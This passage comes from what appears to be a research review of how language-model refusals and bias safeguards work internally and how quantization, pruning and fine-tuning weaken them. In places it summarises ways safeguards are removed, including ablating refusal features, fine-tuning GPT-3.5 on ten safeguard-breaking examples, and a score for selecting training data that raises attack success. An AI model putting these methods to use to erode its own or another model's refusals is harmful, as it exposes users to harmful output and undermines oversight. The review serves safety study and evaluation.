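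In another experiment, with 42 pairs of requests, Olmo 3's refusals depended on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the moral content that the model used to judge right and wrong. Llama's refusals drew on broader moral content. Researchers also disagree about how new the refusal mechanism is. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who showed that base models already refuse many harmful requests, which suggests that safety training partly strengthens something already present.

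### The wording of a refusal

Models also word their refusals differently depending on the reason. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests beyond its abilities, all its refusals of harmful prompts cited its limits as a program. When they steered it along the direction for inappropriate topics, all its refusals cited safety or ethics. Llama was less consistent, and each of these results used only 25 prompts. Two kinds of refusal can therefore look very different to a user even if the same decision produces both.

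This complicates the clearest report of separate safeguards. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied two categories of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, those involving harmful content and those asking about the model's own instructions. An example of the second is a request to reveal the system prompt, the hidden text a developer uses to set up a chatbot. Gemma initially refused or deflected every test prompt in both categories.

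The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 250 features aligned with each category and removed one set at a time. Without the harmful-content features, Gemma refused 55% of harmful prompts but still refused every question about its instructions. Without the features for questions about its instructions, it refused 35% of those questions and 95% of the harmful prompts. Removing random features changed nothing. Each set of features mainly affected refusals in its own category.

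The contrast is real but rests on small samples. With 20 prompts, a refusal rate of 55% means 11 refusals, which is consistent with a true rate from about 32% to 77%. Part of the effect was a change in wording. A judge model separated formal refusals from softer deflections. Removing the second set of features cut formal refusals of questions about the instructions from 65% to 40% and raised deflections from 35% to 50%. The judge's score for how far Gemma complied barely changed.

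In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction to Gemma's activations for ten questions about its instructions. This changed the wording of Gemma's responses but had little effect on whether it refused. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the questions, but the rate of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced rates of 1.13 to 2.16.

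These results are consistent with the evidence for a common decision about harmful requests. The two categories are far apart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25, and one of them isn't a type of harm in the ordinary sense. Joad and colleagues likewise found that removing a safety direction left many refusals unrelated to harm intact. Neither study shows that a model could stop refusing fraud requests while still refusing hate speech requests.

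### Producing a harmful answer

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how models write harmful answers when they don't refuse. They used Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. They collected harmful answers from versions of the models that no longer refused, then estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers and to ordinary tasks. They set to zero the weights that mattered for harmful answers but little for ordinary tasks. This pruning removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama.

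To find out whether different harms depend on the same weights, the researchers pruned weights chosen using one type of harm and tested the model on another. They excluded prompts that belonged to both types. When comparing malware with privacy violation, for example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights chosen from a single type substantially reduced harmful answers in almost every other type, including pairs as different as malware and hate speech. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but almost none of them overlapped with the weights for answering trivia questions.

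Refusal does not explain the whole effect, because the pruned models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer even when the researchers prevented them from refusing. They could still recognize harmful requests and explain the danger. Conversely, impairing refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Removing random weights of similar size had essentially no effect. However, the models refused harmless requests for financial advice more often after pruning.

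Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a dataset of harmless instructions, to see whether the effect of pruning would last. They scored responses to harmful requests on a scale from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific, useful answer.

| Model | Not pruned, after fine-tuning | Pruned, after fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59.4% |
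| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 31.8% |

Pruning kept harmful answers less frequent or less useful in all three models, but the benefit was much smaller in the largest one. The scores are averages over five harm types, so they don't show whether fine-tuning affected all five equally. They also combine the models' willingness to answer with the usefulness of their answers. The pruned models were already more inclined to refuse, so some of the reduction may come from refusals that survived fine-tuning.

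The study offers indirect evidence about the amount of training. With refusals disabled and trivia scores allowed to fall by at most 10 points, pruning reduced Olmo 3's harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after DPO. DPO seems to have concentrated harmful generation in fewer, more separable weights. Yet Latif and colleagues found that DPO slightly increased Olmo 3's share of unsafe answers, so this internal change doesn't necessarily make refusals more reliable. Comparing training stages also can't isolate the effect of having more examples of one harm than of another.

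### Predictions for a little-trained harm

The findings are consistent with one another if refusal involves several steps. A model detects signs of harm, some general and some specific to one type of harm. These signs feed a decision about whether to refuse, which is largely shared across types of harm. When the model refuses, its reason for refusing affects the wording. If it complies instead, another set of weights, also shared across types of harm, helps write the answer.

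A shared decision doesn't guarantee equal robustness. If a type of request produces a harm signal of strength h, and the decision multiplies it by a and subtracts a threshold t, the margin is ah − t. With a = 1 and t = 1, a type with a signal of 4 has a margin of 3, and one with a signal of 2 has a margin of 1. In this example, requests have the same random variation as in the earlier margin example.

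- Halving a, which damages the common decision, lowers the margins to 1 and 0. Failures rise from 0.1% to 16% in the first type and from 16% to 50% in the second.
- Setting a to zero makes both margins −1, and both types fail 84% of the time.
- Halving only the second type's signal lowers its margin to 0 and leaves the first type unharmed.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern would reconcile Joad and colleagues' ablation results with unequal failures under milder damage. If the refusal decision is shared across harms, training on well-covered harms can also protect against a harm with few training examples, provided the model recognizes it. Refusals of that harm would still fail first if its signal is weak. More safety examples might strengthen the signal, but so might pretraining. Refusals of a harm that people discuss widely online could therefore be robust even if safety datasets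 contain little about it.

If a model refused different harms through separate mechanisms, its refusal of each harm would depend more on training examples of that harm. Damage to its refusal of hate speech would not weaken its refusal of a harm that received little training, but training on hate speech would not strengthen that refusal either. Khindkar and Povarova's results make separate mechanisms plausible for kinds of refusal as different as refusing harmful content and refusing questions about a model's instructions. The evidence for separate mechanisms among ordinary harm types is weaker.

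The model uses common weights to produce different kinds of harmful answers, which leads to a different prediction. Once refusal fails, there is no obvious reason for the model to be less safe at this step on harms that received little training, and pruning weights found through other harms should protect against these too. The model's knowledge of a subject could still make some harmful answers more useful than others.

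None of the six studies measured or varied how much safety training each harm received. Orgad et al. and Reblitz-Richardson compared stages of training, which change the treatment of many harms at once. The other studies examined finished models. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that the mix of training data might explain why the harmful-content direction had stronger effects than the other direction, and they propose testing this by varying the mix in fine-tuning. Researchers could extend this test to fraud, self-harm and other harms that differ in how many examples they receive, and measure the strength of each harm's signal before and after fine-tuning.

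## Compression: bias toward different groups, refusals and open-ended answers

Compression doesn't target any particular category, so trained behavior should fail first in the categories where its margin is narrowest. Most of the category-level evidence concerns social bias, and much of it comes from BBQ, a multiple-choice test. A typical BBQ item describes a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a ride by phone and asks which of them is uncomfortable with the technology. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "cannot be determined". Researchers usually attribute a chat model's tendency to choose that answer to its alignment training.

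### How rounding and pruning change the weights

Quantization usually works on small groups of weights, for example 64 at a time. The program finds the smallest and largest weight in a group, spaces a fixed number of levels evenly between them and moves each weight to the nearest level. Suppose a group's weights run from −0.30 to 0.45. At 4 bits there are 16 levels, 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.17 becomes 0.15. At 3 bits there are 8 levels, about 0.107 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.129. The error is at most half the spacing, and the spacing roughly doubles with every bit removed. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group, because the levels have to cover a wider range.

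The simplest method, round-to-nearest, uses only the weights. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods, also run a sample of text, called the calibration data, through the model. GPTQ rounds the weights so that each layer's output on that text changes as little as possible. AWQ reduces the rounding error on weights that multiply large activations.

Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the others alone. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, compared three ways of choosing which weights to remove. Random pruning chooses blindly, and magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. The third method, Wanda, removes the weights with the lowest scores on this formula:

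score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight, and ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of the activations it multiplies on the calibration text. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 with an input of size 2 scores 0.2. Wanda would remove the larger weight because its input is so small on ordinary text.

Calibrated methods protect whatever the calibration text happens to use. That text is usually web pages, code or chat, and it may contain few ambiguous questions about social groups. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, works out the consequence for an idealized quantizer. Let H_j be how much an error in weight j harms the model's predictions on the calibration text, and let s_j be how strongly the same weight moves the margin of some behavior. The quantizer allows weight j an error with variance θ/H_j, where θ depends on the total number of bits available. The noise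 in the behavior's margin then has variance

σ² = θ Σ_j s_j² / H_j

Suppose θ = 1 and two behaviors each have a margin of 1 and depend on a single weight with s = 1. If H is 4 for the first behavior's weight, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the behavior fails 2.3% of the time. If H is 0.25 for the second behavior's weight, the standard deviation is 2 and the behavior fails 31% of the time. The two behaviors were equally strong before compression, so the difference comes entirely from the calibration text. One category could therefore lose more than another that had exactly the same safety training.

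Real quantizers only approximate this ideal. Ferrara also did not measure H for weights involved in bias, but inferred that it is low because open-ended bias seemed to worsen while general ability held up, which is the pattern the argument was supposed to explain.

### New stereotypes at low precision

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three chat models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, using one quantization program throughout. They gave every version the same 12,148 ambiguous BBQ items about age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Each version answered each item five times, with some randomness in its choices. They called an item unbiased if the 16-bit model never chose the stereotypical answer in five runs. The table shows how many of those items drew at least one stereotypical answer after compression, and how much perplexity rose. Perplexity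 measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text and is the usual check on a compressed copy.

| Model | New stereotypes, 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Perplexity rise, 4-bit | Perplexity rise, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

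Perplexity is a poor guide to the damage from compression. Mistral's perplexity rose the least at both 4 and 3 bits, yet it gained the most new stereotypes at 4 bits. Phi may have done worst at 3 bits because it has about half as many weights as Mistral or Qwen, but those two are the same size and their results differ almost threefold.

Sampling noise explains little of this, because the study's averages imply that the model gave the stereotypical answer in about nine out of ten runs on an item that changed at 3 bits. The choice of items matters more. An item that never drew a stereotype can only get worse, while on items that had nearly always drawn one, the share of stereotypical answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6%. There were far fewer of these items, so the overall share still rose, from 17.5% to 24.2%.

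After heavy quantization, the models Rath and Maliakkal tested withheld judgment less often, and their extra guesses were split about equally between the stereotypical answer and the other person. On average, "Cannot be determined" fell from 76.4% to 63.1% of answers, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Stereotypical answers gained 6.7 points, which leaves 6.6 points for answers naming the other person. These averages support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that heavy quantization makes models fall back on stereotypes from pretraining.

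The socioeconomic status category worsened most, by 9.8 points on average across the three models. The researchers suggest this is because pretraining text contains especially deep-rooted stereotypes about rich and poor people. Weak alignment training on the subject could also explain it, but the researchers measured neither, so they can't separate the two explanations.

It also leaves out four of BBQ's nine categories: disability, nationality, physical appearance and sexual orientation. The omission of disability is serious because researchers suspect that safety training neglects disabled people, among other groups.

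### Flips that cancel out

Hua and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 10 models, five quantized versions of each and 13 bias datasets. They tracked individual answers as well as averages. On one dataset of multi-turn conversations, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average bias score did not change significantly. On BBQ and a word-association test, 13% to 14% did. The 21% figure may be too high because it depends on an automated judge.

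The tendency of uncertain answers to flip was stronger on some datasets than on others. On BBQ, 21% of the most uncertain answers changed after quantization, compared with 12% of moderately uncertain ones and 6% of confident ones. On several other datasets, the confident answers hardly changed. The clearest case is SocialStigmaQA, which asks for a decision about someone with a stigmatized trait, such as whether to let children visit a household. The models were nearly certain of the answer "can't tell", and fewer than 1% of their answers flipped.

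These BBQ results measure something different from the new stereotypes above. Hua and colleagues counted the option whose words had the highest average probability as the model's answer. Under this scoring, the models almost never picked "cannot be determined", so their flips on BBQ are mostly switches between the two people in the question. Rath and Maliakkal asked for a single letter, and their models withheld judgment about three-quarters of the time before compression. Their study therefore mainly tests whether a model guesses at all, and a group that is stable in one study could be fragile in the other.

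For each group, Hua and colleagues subtracted the share of answers that became unbiased from the share that became biased. The difference was −14.1 points for short people in a quantized Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights, and +18.6 points for men in one with half a billion. Across all 50 quantized models, the differences for these two groups were only −1.1 and +1.6 points.

Some changes were larger, such as −28.6 points for pansexual people in a small Llama model, but that figure is based on 32 questions, with a 95% interval of about −47 to −9. The study also reports the most extreme results from many groups and models, so chance inflates them. The increase for men is better supported, with 732 questions and an interval of 15 to 22 points, but it applies to one small model.

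Group changes under compression varied by dataset and model family. If developers everywhere neglected the same groups, and neglect made a group's answers fragile, one would expect the same groups to worsen across models instead. Larger models were no more stable than small ones. The number of bits mattered much more. About 2% of average bias scores changed significantly with 8-bit weights, compared with 9% to 13% with the various 4-bit methods.

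In one experiment, Hua and colleagues changed the training of the half-billion-weight Qwen model instead of only observing a finished model. They used 5,322 BBQ questions about six groups, half for training and half for testing. Preference training taught one version to favor the answer that expressed uncertainty over the stereotypical one, which made the model more confident. Another version learned to treat the two answers as about equally likely. The researchers then rounded the weights to 4 bits. The more uncertain the training had left the model, the more of its answers changed after rounding.

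Of the compression studies discussed here, this one provides the best evidence that preference training can protect a behavior by widening its margin. However, it did not vary how much training each group received, so it does not show that a group with more examples becomes more robust than one with fewer. The researchers also acknowledge that the training could have changed something besides confidence.

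The six groups were chosen because answers about them flipped unusually often or rarely. Under 4-bit rounding, 12.3% of answers about men and 10.5% of answers about women flipped, compared with 1.8% for disabled people and 1.5% for old people. If safety data gave disabled people little emphasis, and less emphasis led to more flips, answers about them should have flipped more often than answers about other groups. But a low flip rate doesn't show whether the model treats a group well, since an answer that never flips may have been biased all along.

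### Do gaps between groups widen?

The most systematic comparison of groups found that quantization did little to widen the gaps between them. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) applied seven quantization settings to four models, two of which reason at length before answering. The study covered gender, race and religion, but it also omitted disability.

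Quantization increased bias overall. On ambiguous BBQ questions, the bias score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.8 to 13.0 when AWQ compressed it to 3 bits, although Qwen2.5-14B stayed at 2.2. But the differences between groups mostly stayed the same. In a test of whether models link pronouns to the right profession, the gap in accuracy between men and women usually changed by less than 3 points. Toxic text decreased by similar amounts for all groups, partly because heavily compressed models wrote fewer useful answers of any kind.

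There were two exceptions. On BBQ, bias rose markedly for religion in all the models and for gender in the two that do not reason before answering. And when models were asked to choose who should get some benefit, with "prefer not to answer" as an option, stronger quantization made every model decline less often and favor some groups more. By contrast, the probability of a favorable yes-or-no decision shifted about equally for every group. In both exceptions, the fair response is to withhold judgment, which Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit models also did less often.

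These results are compatible with the large swings that Hua and colleagues report for single groups. Marcuzzi and colleagues looked for consistent trends in three broad categories, while the largest swings occurred in narrow groups within individual models and canceled out when pooled. Averages across models can therefore hide sizable changes in a particular compressed model.

### Pruning and the five BBQ categories

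Rath and Maliakkal used the same five BBQ categories for their pruning experiments, again omitting disability. They pruned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini with each method, removing 10% to 70% of the weights in the main layers.

The worst result came from Mistral with half its weights removed by Wanda. Perplexity rose by only 3.5%, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have thought the model was intact. But stereotypical answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, well above the one third expected from random guessing. The table gives the five categories, with loss in points and as an odds ratio calculated from the reported rates.

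| Category | Stereotypical answers, original Mistral | After Wanda, 50% removed | Rise in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 44.6% | 61.7% | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Gender identity | 29.0% | 50.1% | 21.1 | 2.5 |
| Race and ethnicity | 18.1% | 42.7% | 24.6 | 3.4 |
| Religion | 21.1% | 46.3% | 25.2 | 3.2 |
| Socioeconomic status | 28.4% | 58.5% | 30.1 | 3.6 |

Socioeconomic status lost the most on both scales, as it did under quantization. Age was the worst category before pruning but changed the least.

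The pattern does not extend to the other models. With the same method and the same share of weights removed, stereotypical answers about socioeconomic status rose by 1.7 points in Phi and fell by half a point in Gemma. Age changed most in Phi, improving by 7.7 points. The cause of Mistral's fragile socioeconomic answers was therefore specific to that model, but it could be the training data or anything else about the model.

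When 70% of each model was removed, the three models gave stereotypical answers to between 48% and 59% of the items they had previously answered without bias. Gemma had the highest rate, but its answers were split almost evenly: 33.2% were stereotypical, 33.7% were "cannot be determined" and 33.1% named the other person. Its perplexity had also risen more than sevenfold. Gemma could apparently no longer process the questions and was answering at random, so counting its stereotypical answers as new prejudice would be misleading.

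Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Mistral's result arose because Wanda keeps the weights used to process ordinary text, which may not include those needed to recognize an unanswerable question. Ferrara makes a similar argument about quantizers. The explanation is plausible for Mistral but harder to reconcile with the results for Gemma and Phi, where the same method at the same setting left the overall share of stereotypical answers almost unchanged. Nobody checked which weights Wanda had removed. The practical case for this kind of pruning is also weak, because the zeros took up as much space in the file as the original weights and the pruned models ran no faster on the test hardware.

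### Refusals, multiple choice and free text

Ferrara compared kinds of behavior rather than groups, within one model, Qwen3.6-27B, at precisions from 16 bits per weight down to about 1. The table gives average precisions measured from the model files because labels can be misleading. One build labeled 2-bit averages 2.8 bits per weight, since it stores the attention layers and the output layer more precisely than the rest.

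The open-ended test consists of requests in eight languages that the model can answer with or without introducing a stereotype. Two judges scored the answers: a small model from the same family as the model under test, and an independent model, Claude Sonnet 5.

| Behavior | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
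| Answers ambiguous BBQ items correctly | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Answers general-knowledge questions correctly | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Volunteers a stereotype, independent judge | not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Volunteers a stereotype, same-family judge | not tested | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

Refusals and BBQ answers did not get worse, even at 1.1 bits, where general knowledge had begun to decline. Over-refusal also stayed the same, at about a third of the harmless test requests. But the independent judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of the open-ended answers, and a developer who tested only refusals and BBQ would miss them.

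These results don't show that compression caused the stereotypes. The independent judge's rate was roughly flat from 5.2 bits down, and there is no 16-bit result to show how often the original model volunteers stereotypes. The table shows that the behaviors occur at different levels, but not that compression degrades some more than others. The rise under the same-family judge is only weak evidence that compression had an effect. On a smaller set of answers, that judge's labels were uncorrelated with those of two independent judges, who agreed with each other on 85% of items. An independent judge also reviewed 48 answers that the same-family judge had marked as stereotypical at 1.1 bits and found no bias in 10 of them.

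Bias rose under compression in a second open-ended test, though it barely changed in the first. The second test asks models to continue or reply to biased text, and the independent judge found bias in 13.5% of answers at 5.2 bits and 23.0% at 2.8 bits. With about 960 answers at each precision, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate reached 37.6% near 1 bit, but that model was built differently, so its result is not comparable with the other two. A similar check on Gemma-4-31B was too small to settle whether compression increases bias in open-ended answers. Ferrara treats the effect of compression as provisional.

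The proposed explanation is a version of the emphasis hypothesis. It holds that refusals and neutral multiple-choice answers have wide margins because developers train models directly to produce them. Developers never trained models directly not to volunteer stereotypes in free text, so on this account that behavior has a narrow margin. Ferrara did not examine any training data, so the emphasis is an assumption. The explanation also fits the flat results poorly. If a quarter of the answers already contain stereotypes and many others only narrowly avoid them, much coarser rounding should increase the share that contain them.

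Other differences between the tests could explain the gap in scores. BBQ includes "cannot be determined" as an answer choice, whereas an open-ended request requires the model to write its own answer. BBQ questions may also have been in a model's training data, in which case its high score partly reflects familiarity with the test.

The stability on BBQ is surprising given the losses that Rath and Maliakkal found at 3 bits. The model is newer and several times larger than theirs, and the 2.8-bit build uses more bits for the parts that the build's makers consider sensitive. Hua and colleagues found no general benefit from size, so this allocation of bits, or better training in the newer model, may matter more. Storing weights in about 3 bits does not always make a model lose neutral answers.

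Reasoning before answering might help where quantization does harm. According to the same-family judge, it roughly halved the rate of volunteered stereotypes in Qwen at each precision. In Gemma it made no difference at about 5 bits, with 18 out of 480 answers containing them either way. Given that judge's record, even the Qwen result needs confirmation.

### Refusals by language

The 98% refusal rate combines all harm types, so it could hide a failure in one of them. The evidence that breaks down refusals under quantization does so by language, not by harm type.

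*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three chat models on the same harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, before and after compressing the models in several ways. The table shows the share of safe responses before and after 4-bit compression with GPTQ, the method with the largest losses among those that left all three models usable.

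| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 92.9% → 93.4% | 50.9% → 43.9% | 57.1% → 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |

Scores fell least in English in every model. Qwen is the most informative case because its scores in the three languages started within 6 points of one another. Its English score then fell by 0.1 points, Korean by 6.8 and Arabic by 9.1. Unequal starting levels can't explain much of that difference, and in Llama the non-English losses are larger than the English loss in odds as well as in points. Milder compression to 8 bits with a method called LLM.int8() did less damage. Llama lost 1.9 points in Korean and 3.6 in Arabic, and Qwen's scores rose slightly in all three languages.

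This is what the hypothesis predicts if English received the most safety training, which is likely, though the study did not measure it. English also dominates pretraining, so the models may understand English requests better. The calibration text could also explain the result. The researchers kept the text that each method's inventors had used, which is mostly English, so GPTQ would have preserved the model's handling of English best, whatever the safety training had emphasized. Repeating the test with Korean and Arabic calibration text would help separate these causes.

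Some of the lost safe responses may also have been replaced by nonsense rather than help with a crime, because the judge labeled irrelevant or incoherent replies separately. SmoothQuant, a method that rounds activations as well as weights, damaged Gemma so badly that it produced only unusable text, yet the classifiers for two English tests marked 100% of its replies as harmful.

### Protecting the weights that matter

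If calibration on ordinary text leaves some behaviors exposed, a quantizer could use examples of those behaviors instead. Al Hakim and colleagues built such a method on top of AWQ. For each weight they estimated how sensitive the model is to a change in it, using the average squared gradient of a loss function. They did this for safety examples and for general text, then computed

score = I_safety − β × I_general

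where I is the sensitivity and β sets how heavily general ability counts against a weight. They calculated a matching score for fairness from pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, with a loss equal to the difference in how well the model predicts the two. The weights with the highest combined scores stay at 16 bits, and the rest go down to 4. Each estimate needs only 128 examples.

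Protected models refused more than ordinary AWQ models and often more than the originals. Llama's share of safe responses to Korean requests was 15.2% at full precision, 9.6% with ordinary AWQ and 66.1% with protection. In Arabic, the share was 31.9% at full precision and 89.1% with protection. The safety examples came from AdvBench, an English collection, so the benefit extended to other languages. This may be because refusals in all three languages depend on shared weights.

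Keeping some weights at their original precision should at best restore the original behavior, but the protected model did far better than the original on the safety tests. Mixing exact and rounded weights evidently made the model refuse more readily. None of the four safety tests measures over-refusal, so part of the gain may come from a tendency to refuse that also affects harmless requests. Fairness improved less. On a toxicity-detection test, plain AWQ lowered Gemma's fairness score from 0.487 to 0.412, and protecting weights brought it back to 0.477. Most other changes in fairness were small.

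The main version also keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of 11.2 bits per weight. That is more than an ordinary 8-bit copy, which already stays close to the original, so the experiments with fewer protected weights are more relevant to anyone short of memory. Keeping 20% gives an average of 6.4 bits. At that setting, the attack success rate against Llama on one English test, Do-Not-Answer, was 4.8%, compared with 6.1% at full precision, but accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

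Al Hakim and colleagues compared their importance scores for weights with those from SNIP, an older method. With 20% of weights protected, their method did better on fairness and on one set of harmful requests (6.7% attack success versus 9.3%), while SNIP did better on Do-Not-Answer (3.4% versus 4.8%). The test evidently affects which weights count as critical. Protecting a random 20% of weights would show how much of the benefit comes from finding the right ones.

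## Fine-tuning: which harm types lose their safeguards

Companies and hobbyists often train a finished chat model further on their own data, such as conversations between doctors and patients. Unlike rounding, this fine-tuning moves the weights in a consistent direction, toward the answers in the new data. In its usual form, it minimizes the loss

L = −Σ log p(a_i | u_i)

where u_i is a user's message and a_i is the answer the model should learn to give. The loss counts only the new examples. If none of them is a harmful request, nothing in the loss rewards the model for continuing to refuse such requests. Refusals survive only if the weights they depend on happen not to change much.

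For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples designed to break its safeguards, for less than $0.20. The model then answered nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, also weakened refusals, though less.

To measure the damage, Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. The test, which other researchers now use under the name HEx-PHI, covers illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violations and tailored financial advice. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness scores rose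 across the 11 categories, even after training on Alpaca. A safeguard shared by all refusals would explain this, but separate safeguards could also have weakened at the same time.

Later work shows that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. After training on school math problems, the version of Llama-3.1-8B that was best at math gave harmful answers to 6.9% of the prompts, up from 5.1%. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

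### Recognizing harm but complying more

A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because it no longer recognizes the harm, or because it has become more willing to comply. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in Llama-3-8B. They computed two directions in the model's activations, one from the difference between harmless and harmful prompts and the other from the difference between harmful answers and refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, the two kinds of prompt still formed clearly separate groups. Activations for harmful requests barely moved along the first direction but moved much further along the second, toward compliance. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a stronger compliance signal outweighed refusal.

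In the earlier formula for a refusal's margin, ah − t, this would mean that fine-tuning leaves the harm signal h intact and raises the threshold t. Every harm type would lose the same amount of margin, and those with the weakest signals would fail first. But Zhang and colleagues pooled all their harmful prompts, so the signal for a particular harm could still have weakened.

They also used the compliance direction to predict which training examples would do damage:

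score = (g(y′) − g(y)) · v

Here y′ is the answer in the dataset, y is the model's own answer to the same question, g is the average activation over an answer, and v is the compliance direction. To save time, they estimated g(y) from the question alone. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples raised its attack success rate on HEx-PHI from 7.9% to 65.5%. The rate was 5.2% after training on 1,000 random examples and 1.4% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to do the most damage.

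The score is zero when the answer in the dataset is the one the model would have given anyway. Fraser and colleagues tested that case by training Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This did far less damage than training on the original answers.

### The worst categories in chat models

The best category-level evidence on chat models comes from Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned three models on reasoning, medical conversations, programming and tool use, and repeated each training run three times. They broke down the HEx-PHI results by category for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after the reasoning and medical training.

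Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the prompts, or about four of the 330, all in malware, political campaigning and privacy. The rate rose to 12.4% after the reasoning training and 38.9% after the medical training. Harmful answers increased in every category, most in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Qwen began at 9.1%, with harmful answers in more categories, and rose to 17.9% after the reasoning training and 12.4% after the medical training. Fraud and political campaigning were also among its worst categories.

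Fraud is the most informative case because Llama-3 had a perfect score on it before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning revealed a weakness that the original test had missed. A perfect score on 30 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%, so it could not show whether the model's safety margin was wide or fairly narrow.

Sparse safety training could explain that weakness. Fraud and malware were rare in the training set that Kumar and colleagues filtered, but Llama-3 was not trained on that set, and BeaverTails contains many examples of financial crime. The harm may also be harder to recognize in these categories, because malware looks like other code and campaign messages look like advertising copy.

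### WildGuard's results by category

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed breakdown in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They fine-tuned WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers, on 2,000 Alpaca examples. They then gave it harmful prompts from four benchmarks and had another classifier, Llama Guard 3, judge its responses. The overall attack success rate rose from 9.2% before fine-tuning to 17.1% after.

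The table shows ten of the 22 categories. The counts are inferred from the percentages, which all fit either 10 or 16 prompts per category.

| Category | Before | After | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 10.0% | 40.0% | 1 → 4 of 10 |
| Sexual and adult content | 10.0% | 30.0% | 1 → 3 of 10 |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0 → 3 of 16 |
| Illegal goods and services | 18.8% | 37.5% | 3 → 6 of 16 |
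| Violence | 6.2% | 18.8% | 1 → 3 of 16 |
| Expert advice | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0 → 1 of 10 |
| Chemical and biological | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0 → 1 of 16 |
| Cybercrime and intrusion | 6.2% | 6.2% | 1 → 1 of 16 |
| Physical harm | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 → 0 of 10 |
| Fraud and deception | 10.0% | 0.0% | 1 → 0 of 10 |

Hossain and colleagues write that attack success rose in 14 categories, but their full table shows that it rose in 11, stayed the same in nine and fell in two. They also write that categories starting at 0% got only slightly worse, and suggest that WildGuard's training data covered those harms better.

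The numbers don't support this reading. Hate started at 0% and had one of the largest rises. On average, the six categories that started at 0% rose by 6.9 points, while the other 16 rose by 5.9.

The samples are also too small to rank the categories. The 30-point rise for malware comes from three more harmful answers. The 22 categories appear to combine the lists of three benchmarks, so some subjects occur twice under different names. For hacking, attack success quadrupled in "malware and hacking" but did not change in "cybercrime and intrusion".

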